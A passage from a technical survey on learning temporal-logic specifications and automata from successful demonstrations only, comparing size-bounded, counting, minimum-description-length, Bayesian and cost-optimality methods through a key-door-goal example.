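- is language-minimal, which means that no other formula meeting these two conditions has a strictly smaller language.

The definition is the same for DFAs, with the number of states as the size. The size bound keeps the learner from listing the demonstrations, and language minimality keeps it from returning "true". One language counts as smaller than another only if it is a proper subset. Two formulas that each accept a trace the other rejects can therefore both be answers, and the learner returns one of them.

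Avellaneda and Petrenko (2018), in *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples*, proposed this formulation for DFAs as a way around Gold's theorem. With a limit of b states and a preference for smaller languages, they write, DFAs become identifiable in the limit, meaning that a learner that sees more and more successes eventually settles on the right language. Only finitely many automata have at most b states, so if the demonstrations eventually include every successful trace, they eventually rule out every automaton that rejects a success. The remaining automata accept every success, and the tightest of them accepts nothing else, provided that the task needs no more than b states. If it needs more, the learner ends up with a looser language. The guarantee also fails if the demonstrator never shows some kinds of success, for example because she always follows the same routine.

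### Searching for a tighter formula

Avellaneda and Petrenko's algorithm generates negative examples as it goes. Roy and colleagues built a similar one for LTLf, which works as follows:

1. The program starts with the formula "true" and an empty set N of negatives.
2. A solver looks for a candidate formula of size at most b that accepts every demonstration and rejects every trace in N.
3. If the candidate has a smaller language than the current formula, it replaces the current formula. The program adds to N a trace that the old formula accepts and the new one rejects.
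4. If the candidate has the same language as the current formula, the program bars the solver from proposing it again.
5. Otherwise the program keeps the current formula and adds to N a trace that the candidate accepts and the current formula rejects.
6. The program repeats steps 2 to 5 until the solver finds no candidate, and then returns the current formula.

With the four demonstrations and a bound of 3, the search might go like this.

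| Candidate | Comparison with the current formula | Current formula afterwards | Trace added to N |
|---|---|---|---|
| F g | stricter than "true" | F g | nnnn |
| F k | neither implies the other | F g | knnn |
| X F g | stricter than F g | X F g | gnnn |
| X F d | neither implies the other | X F g | ndnn |

Every other formula of size 3 or less that fits the demonstrations either accepts one of these four traces or is equivalent to X F g. The program therefore returns X F g, which requires the agent to reach the goal at some step after the first.

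The traces in N resemble synthetic negatives, but they only stop the solver from proposing candidates that would not be improvements. They never remove an improvement from the search, because any formula stricter than the current one must reject every trace in N. The program added gnnn because it had already ranked X F g above GOAL for having the smaller language, not because anyone had observed gnnn fail or a procedure had guessed that it would. If the task is GOAL, the mistake is that preference for small languages.

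The result also depends on the order in which the solver proposes formulas. If it had proposed F k first and n U k next, the search would have ended with n U k, which doesn't mention the goal. Both results solve the problem as defined.

Roy and colleagues noticed that this search wastes effort on many candidates that are no tighter than the current one. For DFAs they replaced it with an algorithm that needs no negatives. It starts from the one-state automaton that accepts everything and repeatedly asks a SAT solver for a tighter replacement with at most b states. The replacement must accept every demonstration, accept nothing that the current automaton rejects, and reject at least one trace that the current automaton accepts. The last condition is easy to encode because, if the language of one b-state automaton strictly contains that of another, some trace of length at most b² is accepted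 by only the first. When the solver proves that no such replacement exists, the current automaton is language-minimal.

For LTLf, checking inclusion between languages is harder, so Roy and colleagues use a mixed method they call semi-symbolic. The solver must find a formula that rejects at least one trace the current formula accepts, but the new formula may also accept traces that the current one rejects. If it does, the program adds one of those traces to N and tries again. The trace that separates the two formulas could in theory be extremely long, with a safe limit of 2^(2^(b+1)) steps, or 2^2048 for b = 10.

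### Results on known automata and formulas

Roy and colleagues compared the DFA algorithms on 28 random automata with 2 to 10 states, using 1,000 accepted traces from each. On average, the symbolic algorithm needed 0.14 times as many iterations as the one that generates negatives but took 1.09 times as long. Each of its iterations evidently takes longer, so avoiding negatives did not save time. The two algorithms solve the same problem, and the comparison doesn't measure whether either recovered the original automaton.

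In the LTLf experiment, Roy and colleagues compared the learned formulas with the ones that generated the traces. They took 12 common formula patterns, generated 10,000 satisfying traces of length 10 from each, and set the bound to 10 and the time limit to 1,000 seconds. The semi-symbolic algorithm was on average 173.9% faster than the one that relies on negatives alone. Its formula was at least as specific as the true one in 5 of the 12 cases, compared with 3 for the other algorithm.

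In the remaining cases, the learned formula accepted some trace that the true formula rejects, even with 10,000 examples. This may have several causes. Two of the 12 patterns have 17 and 19 distinct subformulas, which puts them outside the bound. Roy and colleagues also limited the separating trace to eight steps instead of the theoretical length, and they acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee of a language-minimal answer. Even a perfect search may return a formula that neither implies the true one nor follows from it. The formulas in the five better results may also be wrong, because they could be stricter than the true ones and reject good runs.

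Gaglione and colleagues also applied the method to 10,000 traces of a simulated drone, which they had divided into three clusters meant to represent different strategies. They found that the drone either always glides or never does, and that a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll. They report that the clusters were not separable and that the formulas described the whole dataset. A one-class learner doesn't use the other clusters as negatives, so nothing in its objective favors formulas that distinguish one strategy from another. Its size-limited formula may instead describe the physics of flight, just as a formula learned with uniform negatives may describe the physics of the building.

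### How the size bound selects the task

At a bound of 2, the formulas F k, F d, F g, F n, ¬d and ¬g all fit the four demonstrations, and none implies another. Each is therefore a correct answer, and the learner, like Neider and Gavran's program, returns GOAL only by chance. A higher bound allows stricter formulas.

| Bound needed | Formula | Four-step traces accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | F g (GOAL) | 175 |
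| 3 | X F g | 148 |
| 3 | n U k | 85 |
| 8 | F(k ∧ F(d ∧ F g)) (ORDER) | 13 |
| 9 | n U (k ∧ F(d ∧ F g)) | 11 |
| 11 | ORDER ∧ F n | 4 |
| 18 | ORDER ∧ F n ∧ ¬XXXX true | 4 |

From a bound of 3 upwards, X F g fits and is stricter than GOAL, so the learner no longer returns GOAL. A stricter formula also replaces ORDER at a bound of 9, where the learner can require the agent to idle until it takes the key, which excludes the two four-step traces dkdg and gkdg. Even if the demonstrator intended ORDER, the learner can return it only at a bound of exactly 8. The last formula in the table accepts the four demonstrations and no other trace of any length. At a bound of 18 or more, every answer is equivalent to that formula, whatever the task was, so the learner has arrived at the whole-trace rule.

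Choosing the bound therefore means guessing how complicated the task is, and a guess that is one too high changes the formula. More varied demonstrations would make the result less sensitive to this guess. For example, a single run through the window, gnnn, rules out all three of X F g, n U k and ORDER.

The number of states is an even less reliable limit. GOAL needs two states, but another two-state automaton accepts exactly the traces whose last event other than an idle step is the goal. It accepts all four demonstrations but only 85 four-step traces, while GOAL accepts 175. ORDER needs four states, but another four-state automaton also returns to its starting state if the agent, after taking the key, does anything except idle or take the next required step. That automaton accepts only 6 four-step traces, all of which satisfy ORDER. So no state bound makes GOAL or ORDER an answer for these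 demonstrations. This is because a DFA already has a transition for every event in every state, so redirecting one adds no states, whereas each additional condition in a formula usually increases its size.

### Counting accepted traces

In many pairs of languages, neither contains the other, so inclusion cannot rank them. In *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, Bordais and Neider instead compare automata by how many traces of length at most 2b − 2 each accepts. If two automata with b states recognise different languages, they differ on some trace within this length. If one such language is a strict subset of another, it therefore has a lower count, so an automaton with the lowest count is also language-minimal.

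The count also allows a binary search on k, with a SAT solver checking at each step whether some suitable automaton accepts at most k traces. The number of solver calls grows only polynomially with b, while the best known upper bound for Roy and colleagues' algorithm is exponential. Bordais and Neider proved that this check is NP-complete, so a much faster exact method for this measure is unlikely.

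The older algorithm is better in practice. It needed at most about 20 steps on the same 28 samples. Bordais and Neider's implementation, which used integer linear programming instead of a SAT solver, was far slower. They had more success with a heuristic that looks for an automaton with a low count and gives it to the symbolic algorithm as a starting point. This clearly reduced the total time on three of ten difficult instances.

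Counting ranks incomparable languages by giving every trace up to the length limit equal weight. With formulas of size 3 and four-step traces, n U k accepts 85 traces and X F g accepts 148, so counting selects n U k, although that formula does not require the agent to reach the goal. A classifier with uniform synthetic negatives would choose the same formula at that size. The counting learner draws no negatives, but its measure uses the same uniform distribution over traces.

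### Templates and tight parameters

Counting is of little use for continuous measurements because infinitely many signals are possible. In *TeLEx*, Jha, Tiwari and colleagues learn signal temporal logic formulas from successful traces and a user-supplied template. The template fixes the structure of the formula but leaves some numbers open, such as time limits and thresholds. The program searches for values that make the formula true of every trace and as tight as possible. A template for the running example might be "the agent reaches the goal between steps a and c". The tightest values are 3 and 4, so the learned formula includes a deadline, which GOAL and ORDER both lack. The formula can't include the key because the template doesn't mention it.

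The 2019 journal version of *TeLEx* introduces a smooth measure of tightness that lets the program follow gradients, which makes it 30 to 100 times faster than gradient-free methods. This version can also build a formula's structure step by step, so the user no longer has to supply all of it.

An example in *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) shows how much depends on the template. The data were 20 paths through a corridor, ten on each side of an obstacle. The paper used three templates: a range of positions along one axis, a box, and two boxes with a learned time for switching between them. A single box that contains paths on both sides of the obstacle also contains the obstacle, and tightening the box's edges can't exclude it, however many successful paths the learner has. Using two boxes in sequence helps only if neither has to cover both sides at once.

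### Limiting each rule instead of the whole formula

With a bound of 2, the learner had to choose only one of F k, F d and F g, although all three are true of the demonstrations. Ehlers, Gavran and Neider (2020) avoid this choice in *Learning Properties in LTL ∩ ACTL from Positive Examples Only* by limiting the complexity of each rule and allowing any number of rules.

They use universal very-weak automata, which read infinite traces. Such an automaton can be drawn as a set of chains, each describing one forbidden pattern. A chain is a row of states in which a run can stay in its state or move to the next one, but never go back. The automaton rejects a trace if some run reaches the last state of a chain and stays there forever. For example, "every request eventually gets an answer" needs one chain of two states. A run moves to the second state at a request and stays there as long as no answer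 comes.

For a given maximum chain length, the learner collects every chain that rejects none of the demonstrations and combines them all. Combining two rules that fit always gives another rule set that fits, so the tightest language is unique. If a learner combined all the formulas of size 2 in the running example in the same way, it would get

F k ∧ F d ∧ F g ∧ F n ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬g.

Among four-step traces, this accepts only the 12 that contain each event once and begin with k or n. It removes the arbitrary choice, but it requires an idle step and still accepts kgdn, in which the agent reaches the goal before opening the door. Rules of size 2 can't express the order of two later events.

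Ehlers and colleagues tested their method on ten properties from a standard for communication between the parts of a chip. For each property, they drew random infinite traces, discarded those that violated it, and kept 50,000. With the right chain length, the method learned all ten properties exactly. Nine needed chains of two states and took less than a second each. The tenth needed three states, and with only two the learned automaton was too permissive. With longer chains than necessary, learning one of the easy properties exceeded the ten-minute limit and learning another took two minutes.

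Even under these favourable conditions, with a simulated demonstrator choosing at random among all kinds of success, the learner needed several thousand examples. With too few, many accidental patterns fit the sample, so the automata became very large or the program ran out of time. Ehlers and colleagues suggest raising the chain length until the automaton stops changing, but with four demonstrations that procedure would keep adding accidental rules.

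The method converges to the same property under any distribution of traces that gives every successful trace some chance of appearing. This is a much weaker assumption than that the demonstrator chooses evenly among successful traces, but a demonstrator with a fixed habit still violates it because some successful traces never appear.

### Trading size against tightness

Instead of setting a size bound, the minimum description length principle prefers the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. Göbl's bachelor's thesis, *Learning Temporal Properties from Few, Positive Examples*, ranks LTL formulas by a simplicity score, based on size, and a specificity score, based on how many traces satisfy the formula. Göbl reports that this finds properties with less data than related methods and needs no bound.

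The learner must still decide how much tightness is worth one more subformula. In a simple version, each subformula costs c, and describing m demonstrations costs m times the logarithm of the number of traces that the formula accepts. The learner then minimises

c · size + m · ln(number of accepted traces).

With c = 1, this gives the same ranking as the score derived from Muggleton's argument. For the four demonstrations, ORDER beats ORDER ∧ F n only if c is above 1.57, and it beats n U k only if c is below 1.50, so it never wins. GOAL doesn't win either, because it needs c above 2.89 to beat n U k and below 1.52 to beat "true", counted as size 1. Further demonstrations along the same four routes raise all these thresholds in proportion, so neither task wins for any value of c or any number of such demonstrations. Using c saves the engineer from choosing a bound, but the result still depends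 on how closely the demonstrator's habits resemble rules.

### Bayesian inference over task templates

A Bayesian learner multiplies each candidate's prior probability by its likelihood, the probability of the demonstrations if that candidate were the task. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) applies this to formulas built from three kinds of condition: something must always hold, a subtask must eventually happen, or one subtask must come before another. The learner can also use labelled failures, but two of the paper's experiments used only successes.

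Their likelihood is higher for more specific formulas, because each additional condition doubles the likelihood of a demonstration that satisfies the formula. A demonstration that violates the formula gets a very small likelihood. In the running example, a specification close to ORDER has six conditions. Three require the agent to take the key, open the door and reach the goal, and the other three fix the order of each pair of these events. GOAL has only one condition. Each demonstration favours the longer specification by 2⁵ = 32 to 1, and four demonstrations favour it by about a million to 1, before accounting for the prior, which favours GOAL.

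Shah and colleagues compared a likelihood that rewards specific formulas with one that gives every satisfied formula the same value. In a simulation where an agent had to visit four places in a fixed order and avoid threats, the first was better at recovering the full specification. The second favoured simple formulas that the demonstrations satisfied but that captured little of the task. This experiment supports the view that the learner needs a reward for tightness.

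How much structure the learner adds also depends on the prior. Six people gave 71 demonstrations in total of setting a dinner table. The specification required them to place the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. With one prior, the correct specification was always among the five most probable. Another prior, which favours long chains of subtasks, led the learner to add that the fork must come before the spoon, although four of the 71 demonstrations broke this rule. Shah and colleagues count such rules as extra rather than incorrect, because a robot that obeys them still sets the table properly. But if the specification were used to check other people's runs, it would wrongly reject anyone who placed the spoon before the fork.

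In another of their simulations, the agent could visit five places in any order. With ten or more demonstrations, the best estimate under both priors was the correct specification. The demonstrations varied in the order of visits, which mattered for inferring that specification.

### The size principle and the sampling assumption

Shah and colleagues took the idea for their likelihood from Joshua Tenenbaum's account of the size principle, the effect that also drives the score derived from Muggleton's argument. If the demonstrator picks evenly among the successful four-step traces, a demonstration that satisfies both GOAL and ORDER is 175/13, or about 13.5, times as probable under ORDER. For four independent demonstrations the ratio is

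(175/13)⁴ ≈ 33,000.

If a learner's prior makes GOAL 100 times as likely as ORDER, its posterior after the four demonstrations should make ORDER more than 300 times as likely as GOAL. This inference is correct if the demonstrator really chooses at random among the ways to satisfy the specification, because someone who only wanted to reach the goal and picked at random among 175 ways of doing so would be very unlikely to take the key, open the door and reach the goal in that order four times in a row.

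All of this evidence comes from the assumption about how she picks. The table shows how much evidence the same four demonstrations provide under other assumptions. In the rows for longer recordings, the recorder keeps running after the four steps and adds idle steps at the end.

| How the demonstrator chooses | Odds for ORDER over GOAL from four demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Evenly among successful four-step traces | 33,000 to 1 |
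| Evenly among successful eight-step traces | 61 to 1 |
| Evenly among successful 20-step traces | 1.4 to 1 |
| As in the first row, but if she intends GOAL there is a 10% chance that she always follows ORDER out of habit | 10 to 1 |
| Always follows ORDER, whichever task she intends | 1 to 1 |

Recording 16 more idle steps adds no information about the task, but it removes almost all of the evidence for ORDER over GOAL. On long traces, random behaviour satisfies ORDER nearly as often as it satisfies GOAL, so ORDER is no longer much tighter.

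The possibility of a habit limits the odds in a different way. Suppose that a demonstrator who intends GOAL has a probability h of always following the key-and-door routine. The odds for ORDER then cannot exceed 1/h, however many demonstrations she gives. With h = 10%, four demonstrations bring the odds to within a fraction of a percent of the limit of 10, whereas the plain size principle would keep multiplying them by 13.5 with each further demonstration. A learner that leaves h out will be almost certain of ORDER after ten demonstrations, because it counts one observation about her habits ten times.

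Uniform sampling is a poor model of most people, who tend to choose short or easy routes. Maximum-entropy likelihoods are one alternative, giving runs different probabilities depending on the environment and the task. The size principle also favors formulas tighter than ORDER, so the learner will make the idle step compulsory unless it has a strong enough prior against longer formulas or pointless requirements.

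## Failures inferred from what the demonstrator chose not to do

People rarely take more trouble over a task than they have to, so a detour suggests that the direct route would not have worked. If the demonstrator fetches the key and opens the door while a window stands open, a learner can infer that climbing straight in, gnnn, would have failed. Nobody lists gnnn as a failure. The label follows from a model of how she chooses:

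- She wants to complete the task at the lowest cost.
- A cheaper trace was available to her.
- She did not take it.
- So the cheaper trace would not have completed the task.

The reasoning is valid because a demonstrator who minimises cost would have used gnnn if it had completed the task. It is also narrower than the closed-world assumption, since it forbids only unseen traces with a lower cost than the one she demonstrated.

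Which alternatives would have saved the demonstrator something depends on whether she counts time or effort. For the building with the open window, the table measures time as the step of the last non-idle event and effort as the number of non-idle events. For each formula, it gives the lowest time and the lowest effort among the four-step traces that the formula accepts.

| Formula | Time | Effort |
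|---|---|---|
| GOAL | 1 (gnnn) | 1 (gnnn) |
| F(k ∧ F g) | 2 (kgnn) | 2 (kgnn) |
| XXF g | 3 (nngn) | 1 (nngn) |
| F k ∧ F d ∧ F g | 3 (dkgn) | 3 (dkgn) |
| ORDER | 3 (kdgn) | 3 (kdgn) |
| *Cost of the four demonstrations* | *3, 4, 4, 4* | *3, 3, 3, 3* |

If she minimises effort, ORDER explains her runs but GOAL doesn't, because she did three things when one would have been enough. If she minimises time, ORDER still explains her runs better than GOAL, but so does XXF g, which only requires the agent to reach the goal at the third step or later. That formula has size 4, so a learner that prefers short formulas could conclude that the task includes a waiting period.

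On either measure, F k ∧ F d ∧ F g explains the runs as well as ORDER does, and both have size 8. Opening the door before taking the key would have required just as much effort from her, so her never doing it is no evidence about the order.

If the window was shut, the demonstrator had no run available that took fewer steps or less effort than kdgn, so the demonstrations do not favour either formula. The same is true if it was open but she ignored steps and effort.

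### Cheaper trajectories as counterexamples

In *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) used this argument to build a learner for robots. They assume that the demonstrator minimises a cost, such as path length, while satisfying an LTL formula with time limits. The learner must find the formula and the regions of space that its propositions refer to.

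The learner can also infer the regions from the shape of a path. If a robot's path bends where a straight line would be shorter, some constraint must be causing the bend. Under mild assumptions, any locally optimal path satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. These give each constraint a multiplier, which can be above zero only where the path touches the constraint's boundary. At every step, the gradients of the constraints, weighted by their multipliers, must exactly cancel the gradient of the cost. The learner searches for regions for which the demonstrated path meets these conditions. In a toy problem where the robot went out of its way to visit a box, this method recovered the unknown edges of the box exactly. TeLEx, the tightness-based method of Jha and colleagues, found different tight answers depending on where its search ended.

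The KKT conditions compare a path only with slight variations of itself, and climbing through the window is not a slight variation of opening the door. As Chou and colleagues point out, a learner that assumes no more than this about the overall plan can't rule out a formula that is always true. To learn the structure of the formula, their program therefore also looks for entirely different plans:

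1. A solver finds a formula of the current size that accepts every demonstration, rejects every counterexample found so far and satisfies the KKT conditions.
2. A planner searches for a trajectory that satisfies this formula and the known constraints but costs less than a demonstration by more than a set margin.
3. If the planner finds one, the program adds it to the counterexamples as a failure and returns to step 1.
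4. If the planner finds none, the program returns the formula. Whenever the solver finds no formula in step 1, the program raises the size by one.

In the running example, with effort as the cost, the negative example gnnn would rule out GOAL and kgnn would rule out F(k ∧ F g). Each negative is informative because it satisfies the learner's current formula. Whether it is sound depends on how well the demonstrator minimises effort.

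An additional check, which Chou and colleagues call spec-optimality, rejects some formulas without a planner. For each region that the path enters or avoids, the solver checks whether the formula would still hold if that fact were reversed. If it would, and the fact made the path less efficient, then under that formula the demonstrator wasted effort, so the solver discards the formula. GOAL fails this check on kdgn because the trace would still satisfy it without the key.

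If the planner always finds a lower-cost trajectory when one exists, and the demonstrations and the true formula meet some further conditions, the program returns a shortest formula that makes the demonstrations optimal. For complicated robots, Chou and colleagues use a faster planner that can miss lower-cost trajectories, so the formula may be too loose.

### Allowing for imperfect demonstrators

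Since people don't optimise perfectly, Chou and colleagues assume only that a demonstration costs at most (1 + δ) times as much as the best possible run. A trajectory then counts as a failure if its cost is below

(cost of the demonstration) / (1 + δ).

The table applies this to the slowest demonstrations in the running example, which take four steps, with time as the cost.

| Assumed δ | Traces labelled as failures | Number of four-step traces | Which of GOAL, F(k ∧ F g) and ORDER remain |
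|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | those that finish before step 4 | 64 | none, because kdgn gets the label too |
| 1/3 | those that finish before step 3 | 16 | ORDER |
| 1 | those that finish before step 2 | 4 | F(k ∧ F g), ORDER |
| 3 | only nnnn | 1 | all three |

A larger δ makes wrong labels less likely but also removes fewer formulas, and the right value depends on the task. If the task is ORDER, the slowest runs took four steps where three would have been enough, so δ = 1/3 is correct. If the task is GOAL, one step would have been enough, so δ has to be at least 3.

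Chou and colleagues suggest estimating δ from repeated demonstrations. But repeated runs show how much the demonstrator varies, and she may be consistently far from the best possible run. A demonstrator who intends GOAL but always fetches the key produces the same four runs, whose costs of 3 and 4 give an estimate of 1/3 for δ. The learner then rejects GOAL, and 7 of its 16 failure labels are wrong.

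In the main test, a robot arm with seven joints had to press the button on a faucet, grasp a cup and take it to a customer, keeping the cup at a safe angle after grasping it. The two demonstrations were recorded in virtual reality by two people, or possibly by one. With δ set to 0.7, only trajectories that cost less than 59% as much as a demonstration counted as failures. The program found the intended formula after three rounds of about 30 minutes each. The first two candidate formulas let the robot go to the button and the cup in either order, and the planner found trajectories that went to the cup first at much lower cost.

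Both demonstrations also passed through a region unrelated to the task. The formula left it out, partly because passing through it took no extra effort and so needed no explanation. A learner that optimized only for the tightest formula could have made it a requirement.

The same principle can make the program miss a real requirement. In another test, a simulated robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal. From a demonstration on one floor plan, the program learned that the mug comes before the coffee machine, but not that the coffee machine comes before the goal, because the shortest route reached the coffee machine before the goal anyway. It learned the full order after Chou and colleagues added a demonstration on another floor plan, where the robot had to double back.

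Cho and colleagues also use the optimality argument, since their negatives come from policies that earn as much reward as the current formula allows. Their program did better on a prohibition than on an ordered visit. In the example they report for the rule "never enter red, and stay out of blue until you reach green", 1.3% of the runs that obeyed the learned formula broke the true formula, compared with 18.5% for the rule to visit red, green and blue in order.

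### Cheaper behaviour from a learned model

A planner needs to know how the robot moves, and *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) learns this from the demonstrations as well. The method finds forbidden states instead of temporal formulas, but it generates failures by the same reasoning. A neural network learns to predict the robot's next state. The method then takes 24-step stretches of the demonstrations, adds random noise to the actions and predicts what would have happened. If an altered stretch earns more reward than the original, counting an estimate of future reward, the method treats it as a violation.

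Zhang and colleagues prove that such a stretch must break the constraint at some step if the demonstrator is globally optimal and the predictions are exact. If the stretch were permitted, she could have followed it, continued as well as possible and earned more. They don't expect these conditions to hold exactly, so they use the rule as an approximation. The proof also guarantees only that each stretch contains at least one forbidden state, while the training raises the average score of all 24 states, which can push permitted states towards the forbidden side. They justify this by reporting that a substantial share of the states in these stretches are forbidden.

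In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned forbidden region and the true one averaged 0.707 on a scale from 0 to 1. An established method that also had data with possible violations reached 0.425. On five simulated robots, policies trained with the learned constraint broke the true constraint 35% to 97% less often than policies trained with the established method's constraint.

A constraint is easiest to infer when the demonstrator forgoes reward by obeying it. The largest improvement was for a walking robot with a speed limit, from 87.5 violating steps in 1,000 to 2.8. Its reward included forward speed, so almost any change that raised the reward pushed it towards the limit. The smallest improvement, from 83 to 54, was for a running robot that had to stay out of an area behind it. In that task, changing an action affects the robot's position only gradually.

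In a simpler experiment, Zhang and colleagues estimated one boundary from one demonstration, and imperfect demonstrations distorted the results. For two of the robots, the true value was −3, but the estimates were −2.98 and −2.05. The demonstration behind the −2.05 estimate was further from satisfying the KKT conditions. That estimate is too strict because it forbids positions between −3 and −2.05, which the true rule allows.

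### Demonstrators who do better than chance

The cost is often unknown. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, replace it with a single number, the demonstrator's success rate a. By the principle of maximum entropy, they choose the distribution over traces that has this success rate and assumes as little as possible beyond it. Let r(w) be the probability that an agent choosing its actions uniformly at random produces the trace w, and r(φ) the probability that it satisfies the formula φ. The probability of a demonstration w is then

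r(w) · a / r(φ) if w satisfies φ, and

r(w) · (1 − a) / (1 − r(φ)) if it does not.

The learner can estimate a as the share of the demonstrations that satisfy φ. Apart from a term that is the same for every formula, the logarithm of the likelihood of m demonstrations is

m · [a ln(a / r(φ)) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a) / (1 − r(φ)))].

The expression in brackets measures how far the demonstrator's success rate is from a random agent's. It has the same value for φ and ¬φ, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also assume that she succeeds at least as often as a random agent.

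If every demonstration satisfies φ, the likelihood is proportional to (1/r(φ))^m. This is the size principle, except that the rate at which random behaviour in the actual environment satisfies φ replaces the count of traces that satisfy it. With the window open, the odds for ORDER over GOAL are again 33,000 to 1. In the locked building, a random agent satisfies both formulas equally often, so the odds are even, as they should be. There the likelihood also favours GOAL over n U k, by about 3,500 to 1, because a random agent usually takes the key but seldom reaches the goal.

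The likelihood therefore depends on which traces were available, but not on how much effort each one takes. Under GOAL, the demonstrator's failure to produce gnnn is no more surprising than her failure to produce gggg.

The model also allows for mistakes by the demonstrator, so it can misclassify a successful run as a failure. Suppose she adds a fifth run, gnnn, and means it as a success. An exact learner would discard ORDER. This model still favors ORDER over GOAL by about 1,900 to 1 and treats the new run as a failed attempt.

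If two formulas accept the same demonstrations and the first implies the second, the first is always at least as probable, so the learner needs some limit on the formulas it considers. The paper's experiment took as given that a robot in a grid world had to reach a recharging tile and avoid lava. Five demonstrations were meant to convey one more rule, that after stepping in water the robot must visit a drying tile before it recharges. The program picked exactly this rule from 930 short candidate formulas in about 95 seconds, computing the random success rate for only 172 of them.

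### Relabelling the most surprising alternative

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, drop the fixed list of candidates and search among automata. Their method, DISS, uses a related model of an agent that decides step by step and prefers actions that leave it better placed to succeed. The surprise of a demonstration is minus the logarithm of its probability under this model. DISS looks for a small automaton that makes the demonstrations unsurprising:

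1. It samples a task that agrees with the labelled examples so far, with a preference for small automata. At the start there are no labelled examples, and even the demonstrations have no label.
2. A planner computes how an agent pursuing this task would act.
3. For every point where the agent could have left the demonstrated path, DISS calculates how the surprise would change if leaving there became more or less attractive.
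4. It picks a point, normally one with a large effect, and samples a path that leaves the demonstration there.
5. It flips the label of that path. If the sampled task accepts the path, DISS now calls it a failure, and if the task rejects it, a success.
6. It adds this example to the others and returns to step 1.

Suppose the only demonstration is kdgn, the window is open and the sampled task is GOAL. An agent that pursues GOAL and almost never fails chooses about evenly among the 175 successful traces. Of these, 64 begin with g and 37 with k, so the agent would go straight to the goal 37% of the time and take the key first only 21% of the time. It leaves the demonstrated path at the first step 79% of the time and much less often at any later step, so the effect calculated in step 3 is largest at the first step. DISS may sample gnnn there and label it a failure, and the next task has to reject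 it. That task could be ORDER, but it could also be F k, in which case DISS might then label knnn a failure.

Turning a failure into a success is useful when the demonstrator took a risk or when the recording stops early. If the outcome of every action is certain and the demonstrations are complete, the formula in step 3 always gives an effect in the same direction, so DISS only turns successes into failures.

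DISS can discard a wrong label, which an exact learner would keep. It scores each task by adding the size of the automaton to the surprise of the demonstrations. It sometimes rejects a new set of examples that makes the score worse, and every ten iterations it returns to one of the better sets it has found.

In a building where every trace is possible, this score works much like the minimum description length trade-off between size and tightness, so it could also favour a needless rule about idling. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoid this by deleting blank tiles from the examples and merging repeated colours. Doing the same in the running example would reduce all four demonstrations to kdg.

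The DISS experiments used the task with lava, water, drying and recharging tiles, on an 8 × 8 grid where wind occasionally blows the agent off course. In the incremental case, DISS started with knowledge of recharging and lava and received one unfinished demonstration, in which the agent slipped into the water and detoured to a drying tile. It found a probable automaton in fewer than 6 iterations. In the monolithic case, it received two complete demonstrations and no other knowledge of the task.

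Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compared DISS with a version that picks the points at random and with a program that lists automata in order of size. DISS found more probable automata in fewer iterations than either. In the monolithic case, DISS took 542 seconds, the random version 764 and enumeration 617. These times are weak evidence about the speed of the search, because planning takes up most of the time and DISS often returns to automata for which it already has a plan. The researchers therefore base their comparison on iterations.

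The learned automata included the drying rule but differed from the true automaton in cases the demonstrations could not reveal. The paper acknowledges that if a task forbids something absent from the workspace, nobody can learn this from the demonstrations.

The paper also describes a failure caused by redundant actions. Suppose the agent can idle by standing still or by turning on the spot, and both count as n. If DISS changes the last action of kdgn from standing still to turning, the new path is also kdgn, so labelling it a failure labels the demonstration a failure too. A later iteration may correct this error, but the error can seriously slow the search. The paper proposes treating all actions as equivalent until a sampled task gives them different values.

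### Other reasons for a detour

The inference can fail when the demonstrator doesn't know that an easier trace was available. If she doesn't know that the window is open, she will use the door even when her task is GOAL. A planner with a complete map of the building would find the traces she overlooked and wrongly label them as failures.

A demonstrator's equipment can also limit what she shows. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies competent experts who complete tasks inefficiently because they control the robot through a restrictive interface. It aims to let the robot find faster solutions than the expert could show, by learning how close each situation is to the goal. It reports better results than standard imitation methods, especially when the interface restricts the expert. A learner that treated every faster trajectory as a violation would forbid these improvements.

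A learner can mistake a preference for a rule if its cost function omits something that matters to the demonstrator. For example, she may avoid a shorter route through a window because climbing is tiring, although her task allows it. A learner that counts only steps will infer that the window is forbidden. Chou and colleagues' method can learn some cost functions along with the formula. From four demonstrations of a simulated quadrotor, it recovered the weights for movement and rotation exactly, but it was given the quantities that the cost function included. In general, the method's search may never finish when the cost function is unknown.

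Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of an inaccurate cost function by replacing the true reward with a learned one. Violations rose by a factor of about 2 to 6, depending on the robot. Training the learned reward to match the slopes of the true one reduced the violations, but this requires access to the true reward or its slopes.

Recording errors are a separate problem. If a sensor misses the door, kdgn becomes kngn, and the run looks as if it took less effort than it did. Fahim and colleagues deal with such errors by requiring the formula to accept at least one trace within a certain number of changes of the recorded one. This can restore the missing door, but it can't explain why the demonstrator went through it.

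Teaching can strengthen or weaken the inference. A careful teacher would leave out the key if the task didn't require it, because including it would mislead the learner. Her use of the key is then good evidence for ORDER, even if fetching it took no extra effort. Another teacher might show one standard routine every time to avoid confusion, or move slowly and add steps to make each stage clear. Her runs then take extra effort for reasons unrelated to the task, and a learner that expects efficient runs would mistake faster successes for failures. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues leave open which demonstrations a teacher should choose for their model.

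Habit also makes her runs longer than necessary, but a habit is easier to keep when it takes little effort. She may take the key without thinking if it hangs beside the door, but habit becomes a less likely explanation if she fetches it from three floors up while the window is open. A learner can create such situations if it can ask for new demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) does something similar for constraints on a robot's position, by choosing the start and goal of the next demonstration to reduce uncertainty about the constraint. In the key-and-door building, a learner could ask her to start beside the open window. She would then have to walk away from the window to get the key if her task is ORDER, but would have a good reason to climb in if it is GOAL.

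## Testing and correcting manufactured negatives

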